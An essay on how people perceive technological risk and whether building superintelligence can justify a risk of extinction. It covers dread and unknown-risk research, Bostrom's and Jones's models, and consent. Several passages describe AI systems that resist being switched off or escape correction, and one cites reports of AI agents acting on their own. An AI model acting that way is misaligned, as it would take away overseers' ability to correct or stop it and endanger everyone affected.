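Ratings on some of these scales rose and fell together. For example, people usually dreaded activities that they thought could kill many at once. Factor analysis identifies such groups of scales and replaces each group with a single score. Here, two scores, dread and unknown risk, summarised most of the information. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as catastrophic, fatal and instinctively frightening. It scores high on unknown risk if it seems new, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored extremely high on both.

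Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans, after dropping eight who clearly weren't reading the instructions. The order of the 30 items had barely changed in 35 years, with rank correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. They found two similar factors, but dread now accounted for 37% of the variation instead of 21%, while unknown risk fell from 59% to 47%. The dread factor now also included lack of control and, to a lesser extent, involuntariness.

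People had become more content with the risks around them. In 1978, half of all judgments were that an item should be safer, but in 2013 only a quarter were. The ratings for flying, reactors and cars show how loosely dread is tied to what people want done:

| Average rating in 2013 | Nuclear power | Commercial aviation | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (lowest item = 10) | 64 | 34 | 50 |
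| Perceived benefit (lowest item = 10) | 58 | 51 | 60 |
| How many times safer it should be | 2.5 | 0.7 | 7.9 |
| Dread (7 = most dreaded) | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Catastrophic (7 = kills many at once) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Unknown to science (7 = not known) | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Unknown to those exposed (7 = not known) | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Personal control (7 = controllable) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

People dreaded flying far more than driving, but they thought flying was less risky. They would have accepted about 1.4 times as much risk from flying, while they wanted cars to be almost eight times safer. Nuclear power ranked second to handguns in perceived risk, yet they wanted it to be only two and a half times safer. These answers come from the people who had judged risks; those who had judged benefits put the three items in the same order.

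With only 75 participants, the exact numbers are uncertain, and group averages are weak evidence of how any one person thinks. The two factors also depend partly on which hazards are on the list. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including nuclear energy and AI. The nine scales predicted 82% of the variation in perceived risk, but a single factor resembling dread accounted for most of that predictive power, and some measures of unfamiliarity were at least as closely related to it as to the second factor. *Public health crisis as a stress test* likewise found that the nine scales did not always group into dread and unknown risk when Americans judged COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them.

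### How people rate AI

In theory, AI is just the kind of hazard we would expect to frighten people. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026), a study of how Americans' views of AI relate to their worries about road safety, describes AI as typically novel and hard to control, and traffic as familiar.

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 Italian workers about seven digital hazards, including malware, phishing and generative AI such as ChatGPT. AI was the least familiar of the seven and scored high on dread, yet the workers rated it and internet browsing as the least risky. Perceived risk rose with dread for every hazard, but had little to do with unfamiliarity. The workers were judging programs that write text and make pictures, which are very different from the systems that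 worry people like Hubinger.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a German survey, covered a wider range of possibilities. A representative sample of 1,100 people each rated a random 15 of 71 scenarios for the next decade, which included AI raising living standards and AI seeing humans as a threat. Perceived risk and benefit together predicted 96% of the variation in how positively people viewed the scenarios on average. Benefit counted for somewhat more than risk (the standardised weights were 0.71 and −0.50), and how likely people thought a scenario was made no significant difference.

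That last result means we can't read such ratings as estimates of expected harm. It doesn't necessarily show a failure to think about probability, since you can think a cure for cancer would be wonderful without expecting it soon.

The weight people give to risk also varies. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) made a much smaller comparison, of 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. The German participants gave benefits about twice as much weight as risks, while the Chinese participants weighted them almost equally. These were convenience samples, so they can't represent either country.

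Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, put the same 71 AI scenarios to 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit, and this difference is the hardest to attribute to public ignorance. An expert may well know better than a patient how often an AI system will misdiagnose an illness, but that knowledge doesn't determine how many misdiagnoses are worth accepting for a cheaper health service.

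### The case that these reactions mislead people

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued since the early 2000s that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect. In one experiment he relies on, published in 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance of losing it was 1%, and $18 when it was 99%. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so making the shock 99 times as likely raised the amount people would pay by less than half.

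Sunstein counts fear as a real harm and accepts that people may care about more than the number of deaths. But he wants governments to respond to people's values and not to their factual mistakes, and he recommends cost-benefit analysis as a check. Without such a check, he warns, fear of one danger can drive people towards a greater one.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which seems to have led to more road deaths. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in the previous five years, and in 2004 he estimated that 353 extra people had died. In 2006 he extended the period to a year and put the toll at about 1,600, roughly six times the number who died on the four hijacked planes.

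The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated in 2009 that the switch to driving caused 327 deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's first estimate. They thought the total might be as high as 2,300. But they attributed the switch to the inconvenience of flying as well as to fear, and someone who drives to avoid a long security queue isn't acting out of dread.

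Jenny Su and colleagues questioned the explanation in the same year. They found that road deaths had risen in the Northeast but not across the country, and that impaired driving had risen too, which suggested that stress was to blame. In 2012, Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer compared the states. Deaths had risen most where people were driving more, and the extra driving depended more on whether a state had plenty of highways and cars than on whether it was close to New York.

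Attacks on transport don't always lead to more road deaths. After bombs killed nearly 200 people on Madrid's trains in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains, but Alejandro López-Rousseau found no such increase.

Avoiding planes very probably caused extra deaths in 2001, although the estimates differ too much for any one figure to be reliable. Whether it was a mistake at the time depends on what people could have expected. Nobody knew in October 2001 that there would be no more hijackings. But Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that flying would have been as dangerous as driving only if attacks on the same scale had happened about once a month, and few people who chose to drive can have expected that.

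### The case that they reflect what people value

Slovic agrees that the public gets facts wrong, but he thinks ordinary people have a richer idea of risk than experts do. When his group later compared the two, League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it 20th. Yet the same laypeople estimated that nuclear power causes the fewest deaths of any item in an average year. They evidently knew that reactors rarely kill anyone, and meant something other than yearly deaths by "risk".

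*High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, argues that laypeople are not simply irrational, because they consider catastrophe, control and threats to future generations, while experts concentrate on estimated fatalities.

This is good evidence that people care about more than average death tolls, but weaker evidence that they give these other concerns the right weight. Someone can know a normal year is safe and still greatly overestimate the chance of a disastrous one.

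The law professor Dan Kahan, writing with Slovic and two others in 2006, objected to Sunstein on political grounds. Kahan's research suggests that people's beliefs about danger follow their views of how society should work. Egalitarians who distrust big business tend to see industrial hazards as serious, while individualists who value free markets tend to play them down. If so, people who argue about reactors are partly arguing about what kind of society to have, and officials who treat one side as confused are taking the other side in that political dispute.

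Religious and moral outlooks seem to matter in the same way. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Americans' views of climate change, pandemics, nuclear conflict and new technologies are strongly linked to their beliefs about the end of the world, including who or what would cause it.

Kahan's findings can just as easily support Sunstein. If someone believes reactors leak because of a dislike for the companies that run them, their values have shaped a factual belief, which may be false. People's values should influence how much a leak matters to them, but not whether they think one has happened.

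Sabine Roeser, a Dutch philosopher, argues that sympathy, indignation and fear can help us notice morally important features of a risk, such as one group facing the danger while another profits. Someone who felt nothing might calculate the deaths correctly but miss this. Roeser accepts that emotions can be mistaken, and thinks people should check them by reflecting on the facts and imagining how others are affected.

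So Roeser and Sunstein both accept that some fears should be trusted and others shouldn't. They differ mainly on how often fear is informative. We can't use a general answer to settle whether it is informative about AI, because dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control can each refer to quite different things.

### Dread as a cost and dread as a mistake

A passenger who spends three hours in dread is worse off even if the plane lands safely. In the break-even formula, this lowers the benefit of the flight, which lowers the maximum crash risk that it is rational to accept. But dread can also make people overestimate the chance of a crash, or ignore how likely one is.

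One way to tell whether someone wants to avoid fear or has misjudged the risk is to imagine taking the fear away. Suppose a nervous passenger could take a harmless pill and feel calm for the whole flight. If they would then happily board, they wanted to avoid the fear itself, but if they would still refuse because they think the plane will probably crash, they have the probability wrong.

On this test, dread of flying seems to be mostly a harm in itself. The participants in 2013 dreaded flying but didn't rate it as especially risky. The dread can even be bad enough to justify driving instead. Sivak and Flannagan found that driving the length of a typical non-stop flight was about 65 times as likely to kill you as flying. If the chance of dying on a flight is one in 8.3 million, the drive carries a risk of about one in 130,000. For someone with forty years left to live, the extra risk shortens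 life by less than three hours on average. A person who is terrified of flying might reasonably accept that, although the extra traffic also endangers other people on the road.

Dread of nuclear power is harder to defend in this way. Fear does real damage after an accident, and planners should take it into account. Authorities in Fukushima Prefecture have attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the hardship and disruption that followed the 2011 disaster, including the evacuation, while the Japanese government has attributed one to radiation. (Without any evacuation, radiation would probably have harmed more people.)

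But Fox-Glassman and Weber asked participants to judge the risk of dying, and the participants still rated nuclear power above cars. For American reactors to kill as many people on average as cars do, they would need to have one accident every century that killed four million people. Distorted probabilities are a likelier explanation for the ratings than a belief that a single huge disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years. That belief could narrow the gap, but people would have to consider the disaster vastly worse to close it.

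If the chance of AI killing everyone is anywhere near 1% a year, the anxiety people feel about it is trivial by comparison. Few worried people would be satisfied with a pill that removed only their anxiety. Their case has to rest on how likely extinction is and how bad it would be.

We can therefore test whether someone is neglecting probability by asking if their view on AI would change with the risk. Someone who wants to stop AI at a 10% risk of extinction should be able to say how low the risk would have to be to change their mind. Scott Aaronson passes this test because he has named 2%. A person who would object just as strongly at one in a billion is neglecting probability, as the people facing the electric shock did. An enthusiast who would go ahead at any level of risk is also neglecting probability, and may feel no dread.

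### Missing evidence and mere novelty

"Unfamiliar" can describe a hazard that nobody understands, or a person who hasn't looked at the evidence. The 1978 questionnaire sensibly had separate questions about what scientists know and what the exposed people know. In the 2013 replication, the gap between the two ratings was much wider for vaccines than for the average hazard. Respondents thought scientists understood the risks of vaccines fairly well (2.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, where lower means better understood) but that the people being vaccinated did not (4.3). A parent who doesn't understand those risks needs better information, which a stricter safety limit would not provide.

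We can find out which kind of unfamiliarity this is by looking at what happens as people learn more. If their worry fades once they see a long record of the same technology in use, it was probably a reaction to novelty. If people who have studied the evidence still disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand, the evidence is inadequate.

Airliners have a long safety record, so a first-time passenger's nerves come from their own inexperience with flying. That record is weaker evidence about a new model of aircraft, because it comes mostly from other designs. In 2018 it would have been reasonable to be a little more wary of the 737 MAX than of older models, even though both had passed certification.

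Nuclear power was an outlier on unknown risk in 1978, but in 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 items. By then, engineers had thousands of reactor-years of experience and several meltdowns to learn from, so the fall in unfamiliarity reflects better evidence. Better evidence isn't always reassuring, though, since meltdowns have been more frequent worldwide than the 1975 American study calculated.

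Familiarity can also make people too relaxed, as it did with NASA's managers and the shuttle's eroding seals. Across the 30 items in 2013, people tended to rate well-understood hazards as riskier, presumably because some hazards, such as handguns and smoking, are well known to be dangerous. When Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed all nine scales together, newer technologies seemed riskier, but so did those whose dangers were well known to the people exposed. The scales overlap so much that we shouldn't read much into these separate effects, but they are a reason not to treat "new" and "poorly understood" as the same thing.

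If worry about AI were only a reaction to novelty, the people who know least about AI should worry most, but the evidence that they do is poor. Field found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Before the Harvard event on extinction, Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between how much people had read or heard about the subject and how high they put the risk. Afterwards the average estimate was six percentage points higher, and it rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had known only a little. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. Only about 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

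None of this shows that learning about AI makes people's estimates more accurate. The Harvard audience had come to hear about a book that argues the risk is high, and people may study AI safety because they are already worried. The academic experts surveyed by Brauner and colleagues saw less risk than the public did, but they were rating 71 scenarios, most of them less drastic. What people learn probably matters. Using a chatbot every day makes it familiar but provides little evidence about a future system that could outwit its developers.

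The public is paying more attention to AI. GZERO Media (2026) reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. We can't measure a change by comparing this survey with the British one, because this one asked about concern in general and the British one asked about extinction. But if AI worried people only because it was unfamiliar, we would expect the worry to shrink as AI became part of daily life.

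The better explanation is that we lack evidence on extinction. Well-informed people's estimates still differ enormously, and there is no record of similar systems that could settle the question. Giving the public more information about AI won't make the odds known. Whether unknown odds call for extra caution is the problem of ambiguity aversion.

### Having no control and letting someone else drive

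In the 1978 study, control meant being able to avoid death by your own skill or diligence. Commercial aviation scored low because passengers can't do this. Surgery scored almost the same, but giving patients control of the operation would not make it safer. Driving scored much higher, even though it is far more dangerous than flying.

People also tend to overrate their own control. On average, the Italian workers in the study by Carbone and colleagues thought they were less at risk from cyber threats than others of the same age and expertise, which can't be true of the average person. IT workers, who had the most confidence in their expertise, showed the strongest bias.

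When something starts to go wrong, somebody has to notice in time, know what to do and have the means to do it. If the pilots, surgeons or operators can do this, and have done it before, your own lack of control adds nothing to the danger. You might still object to someone else deciding for you, but that is a complaint about consent. Brauner and colleagues cite a British study in which people felt powerless over AI because governments and companies were driving its development. Giving the public a vote would answer that complaint without making the technology any easier to control.

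Flying passes this test most of the time. Pilots train for engine failures and usually land safely. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the pilots couldn't overcome the software, so the aircraft was out of control for those few minutes. But people can usually prevent the next crash. Regulators could ground the fleet, and Boeing could change the software before the planes flew again.

Reactor accidents are harder to control. At Three Mile Island the containment building worked even though the operators had made mistakes. At Fukushima the tsunami knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors, and the operators couldn't prevent three meltdowns. Authorities could still move people away and shut down other plants. People who live near a reactor therefore have some reason to worry about control beyond the fact that somebody else runs it, because the operators can lose control too.

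With AI, the answer depends on which system we mean. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, and the user's lack of control resembles an airline passenger's. The extinction scenarios concern systems that nobody can correct, either because they resist being switched off or because people notice the problem too late. The plane question blurs this difference. People answering it imagine being helpless passengers while a crew does its best, whereas the AI researchers in the 2022 survey were asked about a future in which, in effect, nobody can correct the system.

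If that scenario is realistic, lack of control is as good a reason for caution as there could be. But describing a system as uncontrollable doesn't show that anyone will build one. The relevant evidence would come from trying to stop or retrain capable systems with some incentive to resist, and from real incidents. It matters how soon people discovered each failure, whether they could reverse it, and whether discovering and reversing failures gets harder as the systems improve. The incidents Axios reported in 2026 of AI agents acting on their own are a reason to take the danger seriously, because they are failures of control in the relevant sense. But as long as people can detect such failures and shut the agents down, the failures are more like an engine fault the crew can handle than a plane nobody can fly.

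## Can the benefits of AI justify a risk that no air passenger would take?

People who accept that AI might escape human control can still want to build it if they expect large enough benefits should it go well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most ambitious version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to heart surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease might live for several more months without surgery. The operation could kill them, but if it works they gain many healthy years.

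Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in roughly this position. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades. He replies to the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which works out at a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the probability of disaster is x, launching raises life expectancy if

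(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the break-even formula with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40.

If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit on acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. A 10% risk is worth taking for about four and a half extra years, as it is for the passenger with 40 years left, if there is no safer way to get them. Bostrom's case for accepting a 10% risk is therefore much stronger than his case for accepting 97%, because it doesn't require believing that people would live for a thousand years.

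### How long is it worth waiting?

A patient can sometimes postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. An AI launch can also be postponed, so Bostrom models safety research as reducing the risk from AI by a fixed percentage each year, while people die at a rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. The best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer save more expected life than would be lost by waiting. He also calculates the results for someone who values each future year of life 3% less than the year before.

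| Yearly fall in AI risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Same, with discounting | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Same, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | None | None | None | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

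Without discounting, the best waiting time is short if safety research is either very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. At a starting risk of 10%, launching at once is best under Bostrom's formula unless research can cut the risk by about a fifth each year.

That last result depends on a simplification that exaggerates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year, which is a third of the model's 2.5%. Bostrom gets the higher rate by spreading deaths evenly over 40 years, although most will come late. With the actual death rate, waiting is worthwhile at a 10% risk if research cuts the risk by about 6% a year, and the eight-month wait in the table becomes several years.

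Discounting matters even more for the simple choice between launching now and never launching. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can also favor an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants that life to start sooner.

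Bostrom recognises that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He therefore adds a version in which extra years gradually lose value, at a rate taken from health economics. It also includes the 3% discount and assumes that life after success is twice as good. In this version, even a fairly cautious person who starts with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should launch after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%.

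His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then perhaps pause before using it widely, because they will learn most about safety once they can study the system itself. In several of his scenarios the best pause is 1.3 years. That figure follows almost directly from his assumption that safety research goes unusually fast for the first 1.3 years after the system exists and then slows down. His general advice to leave some time for testing the finished system is more convincing than any specific length of pause.

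### How much is extra wealth worth?

Besides longer life, AI could bring faster economic growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for that growth. His paper, *The AI Dilemma*, has nearly the same title as Harris and Raskin's talk.

In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people use it. They can stop at any time, keeping the wealth they have gained and facing no further risk. Another year of AI therefore makes everyone 10% richer from then on, at the price of a 1% chance of losing everything. If a year of life is worth v times what a person consumes in a year, they should continue as long as

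0.10 > 0.01 × v,

that is, until v reaches 10. Jones starts with v at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because another purchase matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more.

How quickly v rises depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

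| γ | How long to use AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2.4% |

Changing a technical assumption about the value of money therefore lowers the acceptable risk from one in three to about one in forty. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2% instead of 1%, people should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, they should never start, whatever γ is.

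When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only one sixth more valuable than it is now, on Jones's numbers, so nobody should accept a one-off risk above one in seven to get it. This is a good reason to doubt that a large enough economy would be worth almost any risk, as people who expect AI to bring abundance often seem to assume.

Longer lives change the result because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Suppose γ is 2, people die at a rate of 1% a year, and they discount the future by another 1% a year. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, people should accept a one-off extinction risk of about 5%. If AI also halves the death rate, they should accept about 29%. Cures for disease would therefore do far more than economic growth to justify the risk.

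Jones's simple model leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Houlden (2024) adds this possibility in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the original code had hidden some cases where pausing was the best choice.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson considered a different benefit in *Should GPT exist?*, which he wrote in February 2023 while working on AI safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 0.02 (2%).

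His reason was mainly curiosity. He imagined AI explaining consciousness, finding the true quantum theory of gravity or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

Some readers took the 2% as his estimate of the danger. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it was the risk he would accept. He then gave a separate estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured continuing "with extreme caution".

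Bostrom's simplest limit on acceptable risk is nearly fifty times Aaronson's, although both men are sympathetic to building AI. Aaronson weighed knowledge against humanity's survival, while Bostrom weighed people's remaining years against many more years for the same people. Neither number is a general limit for AI, and quoting either without stating the benefit considered is misleading.

### The people Bostrom leaves out

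Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short existing lives, and the generations who would never be born don't count.

How long we should wait depends greatly on whether we consider people alive today or humanity as a whole. Someone alive today risks dying before the benefits arrive, a chance Bostrom puts at 2.5% a year. Humanity survives the deaths of its members, so delay exposes it only to the chance that some other catastrophe ends it in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that it is best to keep waiting while each year of safety research improves the odds of survival by more than other dangers reduce them.

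If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, then by Binder's rule humanity should wait about 29 years and launch when the risk is just under 1%. In Bostrom's model, the same AI risk justified waiting eight months and launching at about 19%. But counting future people doesn't always require near-perfect safety. If research cut the risk by only 2% a year, Binder's rule would allow a launch at nearly 5%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

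Even a modest concern for the future changes Bostrom's results. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran his model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the launch moved from eight months to 11 years away. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. That seems a very good trade for anyone who cares at all whether humanity continues.

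Another critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality, and we would probably not exist. The simplest model supports this objection, because in it a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is enough to justify a 97% chance of extinction.

Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", which gives weight to several ethical theories, and thinks it useful to work out what each implies. Several of his earlier papers focused on future generations instead. He had planned a similar analysis of this question but set it aside, and he warns that it might never get done.

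This is a fair defence of writing the paper but a weaker one of its conclusion, which calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that this holds only from one point of view. Ageing is a fatal condition for each of us but not for humanity as a whole, so from humanity's point of view the operation looks much more like elective surgery on a healthy patient.

### Would people accept these odds?

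Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model is also wrong about the people it includes. He said they want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and many want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that people also love their ageing parents, which favours an earlier launch, and that AI could help people understand the world. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

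Other readers doubted that most people want to live for centuries. If they don't, refusing the gamble can be consistent. Someone who turns down a 10% risk must value the life that success would bring at less than a ninth more than the life they already expect. That makes sense for someone who thinks 80 good years are enough, though it would be strange for someone who longs to live to 1,000.

Bostrom suspects that people are content with 80 years of life because they associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that old people value their lives more than others suppose. But it is poor evidence that they would risk their remaining time to gain more, since people unwilling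 to give up more than a month might be just as reluctant to risk all of it.

The model also averages over people whose interests conflict. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Not everyone in that position agrees. Häggström, who is 58, calls the paper's enthusiasm for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. (A heart patient also gets to decide for themselves, whereas most people have no say in what AI companies do.)

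### Killing 97% of people to save the rest

In a footnote to *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper pointed out that killing 97% of people today to give the other 3% 1,400 years of life would then pass the same test as the gamble on superintelligence. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 0.03 × 1,400 = 42.

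Bostrom replied that the simple model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy rises, and ignores how the gains are distributed and whether extra years lose value. But adding those refinements one at a time doesn't remove the problem. With a 3% discount rate, killing 40% of people so that the other 60% could live for 1,400 years would still raise the average. To rule out such trades, we have to object to killing some people to benefit others, and an average can't capture that objection.

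A gamble in which everyone faces the same odds is morally different from a plan in which somebody picks the victims in advance, and defenders of the gamble might point this out. But a lottery to pick the victims would also give everyone the same odds. Each person would have a 3% chance of a very long life in both cases, and the lottery would be certain to leave 240 million people alive, while the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive. Anyone who finds the lottery monstrous should therefore hesitate to call the gamble reasonable.

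### How much depends on the starting assumptions

One critic complained that the conclusion was built in from the start. If AI can make people live for 1,400 years and nothing else can, a person-affecting view will obviously favour taking huge risks. Changing the assumptions of the simplest model shows how much the answer depends on them:

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's simplest case | 97% |
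| Only one person in ten gets the longer life | 77% |
| Failure is as bad as success is good | 49% |
| Future years count 3% less each year | 44% |
| Success adds only 20 years | 33% |
| One person in ten gets the longer life, and future years count 3% less | 7% |

The third row represents a worry several readers raised, that a badly designed or badly used AI could trap people in lives worse than death. In the last row, two changes, each quite plausible, bring the limit below the 10% in the plane question. Other changes would raise it, such as assuming that life after success will be much happier. We can use the model to find out which assumptions matter, but we can't use it to conclude that a high risk is acceptable until we have evidence for those assumptions.

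Bostrom's weakest assumption may be that without superintelligence, people will keep ageing and dying at current rates. Critics pointed out that he assigns no probability to medicine slowing ageing without it, and that less powerful AI might help with this. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but noted that it has been slow. In his paper's example, if we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would be no worse for people than waiting ten is now.

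Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and an attempt to pause might push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't make a high risk of extinction more acceptable.

### When AI is like a flight and when it is like surgery

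Refusing the plane is easy because the trip is worth little compared with the passenger's life and a far safer flight leaves later. Bostrom's argument shows that we can't assume either is true of AI. A person who would never board a plane with a 10% risk of death could accept the same risk from superintelligence without contradiction, if they expect superintelligence to add many years to their life and see no safer way to gain those years.

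But the surgery comparison also needs support. A cure for ageing can help justify the risk of a new AI model only if that model makes the cure more likely or brings it sooner. Someone who defends the model because it will save office workers time is offering a benefit more like that of a flight, and can't use the cure to justify the risk.

Whether a person benefits from waiting for safer AI, as a passenger might wait for a safer flight, depends partly on how likely they are to die in the meantime. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so if a year of research would lower the extinction risk from 10% to 9.9%, waiting would improve their chances of survival. A patient with a year to live may die before safer AI arrives, and could reasonably prefer to take the higher risk now.

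## Does it matter that most people have not agreed to the risk?

People who think planes are too dangerous can choose not to fly, but planes can still fly over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under the route between two large cities. He never flies and wants nothing that planes bring, and nobody asked him about the route. He is killed by debris that falls from a passing plane.

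If an AI system could kill everyone, we all face the danger as Jeb does, and refusing to use chatbots does nothing to protect us. The people who build AI may accept the risk for themselves, but they also impose it on eight billion others. The benefits are less evenly spread. Someone who hopes AI will cure their illness gets something in return for the risk, as a passenger does, while someone who expects nothing from AI bears the risk without expecting any benefit, like Jeb.

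The plane question is whether you would board, which makes the risk one you choose. A closer question would be whether other people should be allowed to board a plane that has a ten percent chance of crashing into your house. Starr's claim that people accept voluntary risks 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones rests on poor data, but Hansson is surely right that it makes a moral difference whether I risk my own life or somebody else's to earn myself a fortune.

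### Why a patient's consent is a poor model

A surgeon needs the patient's informed consent to operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this gives one person without medical training a veto, even against many expert physicians. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) discusses proposals to use informed consent to justify technological risks as well.

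Consent is hard to require for a technology because it usually affects many people at once. If everyone has a veto, you can stop me from driving in your town, and I can stop you from heating your house with coal. Hansson calls the result a "society of stalemates". But if people can't refuse, they haven't consented in the medical sense.

Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, gives two further reasons why the medical model fails. Planners often can't identify exactly who will be affected, and asking for consent invites the public to accept or reject a finished proposal when people should also help develop the alternatives. The first problem doesn't arise with extinction, which would affect everyone. The second is more serious for AI, because a vote for or against superintelligence would leave out options such as building it more slowly or building only narrower systems. Hansson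 thinks informed consent can still work between a company and its individual customers or employees. A customer can consent to the risks of using a chatbot, but not to a risk of extinction that other people would share.

### Can voters consent for everyone?

Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress. He asks instead for collective democratic consent, which would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who are well informed about it. In August 2025 he wrote that we had neither. In 2026 he asked for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticised Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

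Democracies already make decisions this way about wars, taxes and nuclear plants. But a vote doesn't let each person refuse, as a patient can. If 51% of the world's eight billion people agreed to superintelligence, about 3.9 billion would still face a risk they had not accepted. Häggström's proposal is better seen as a way to make the decision legitimate than to obtain everyone's consent.

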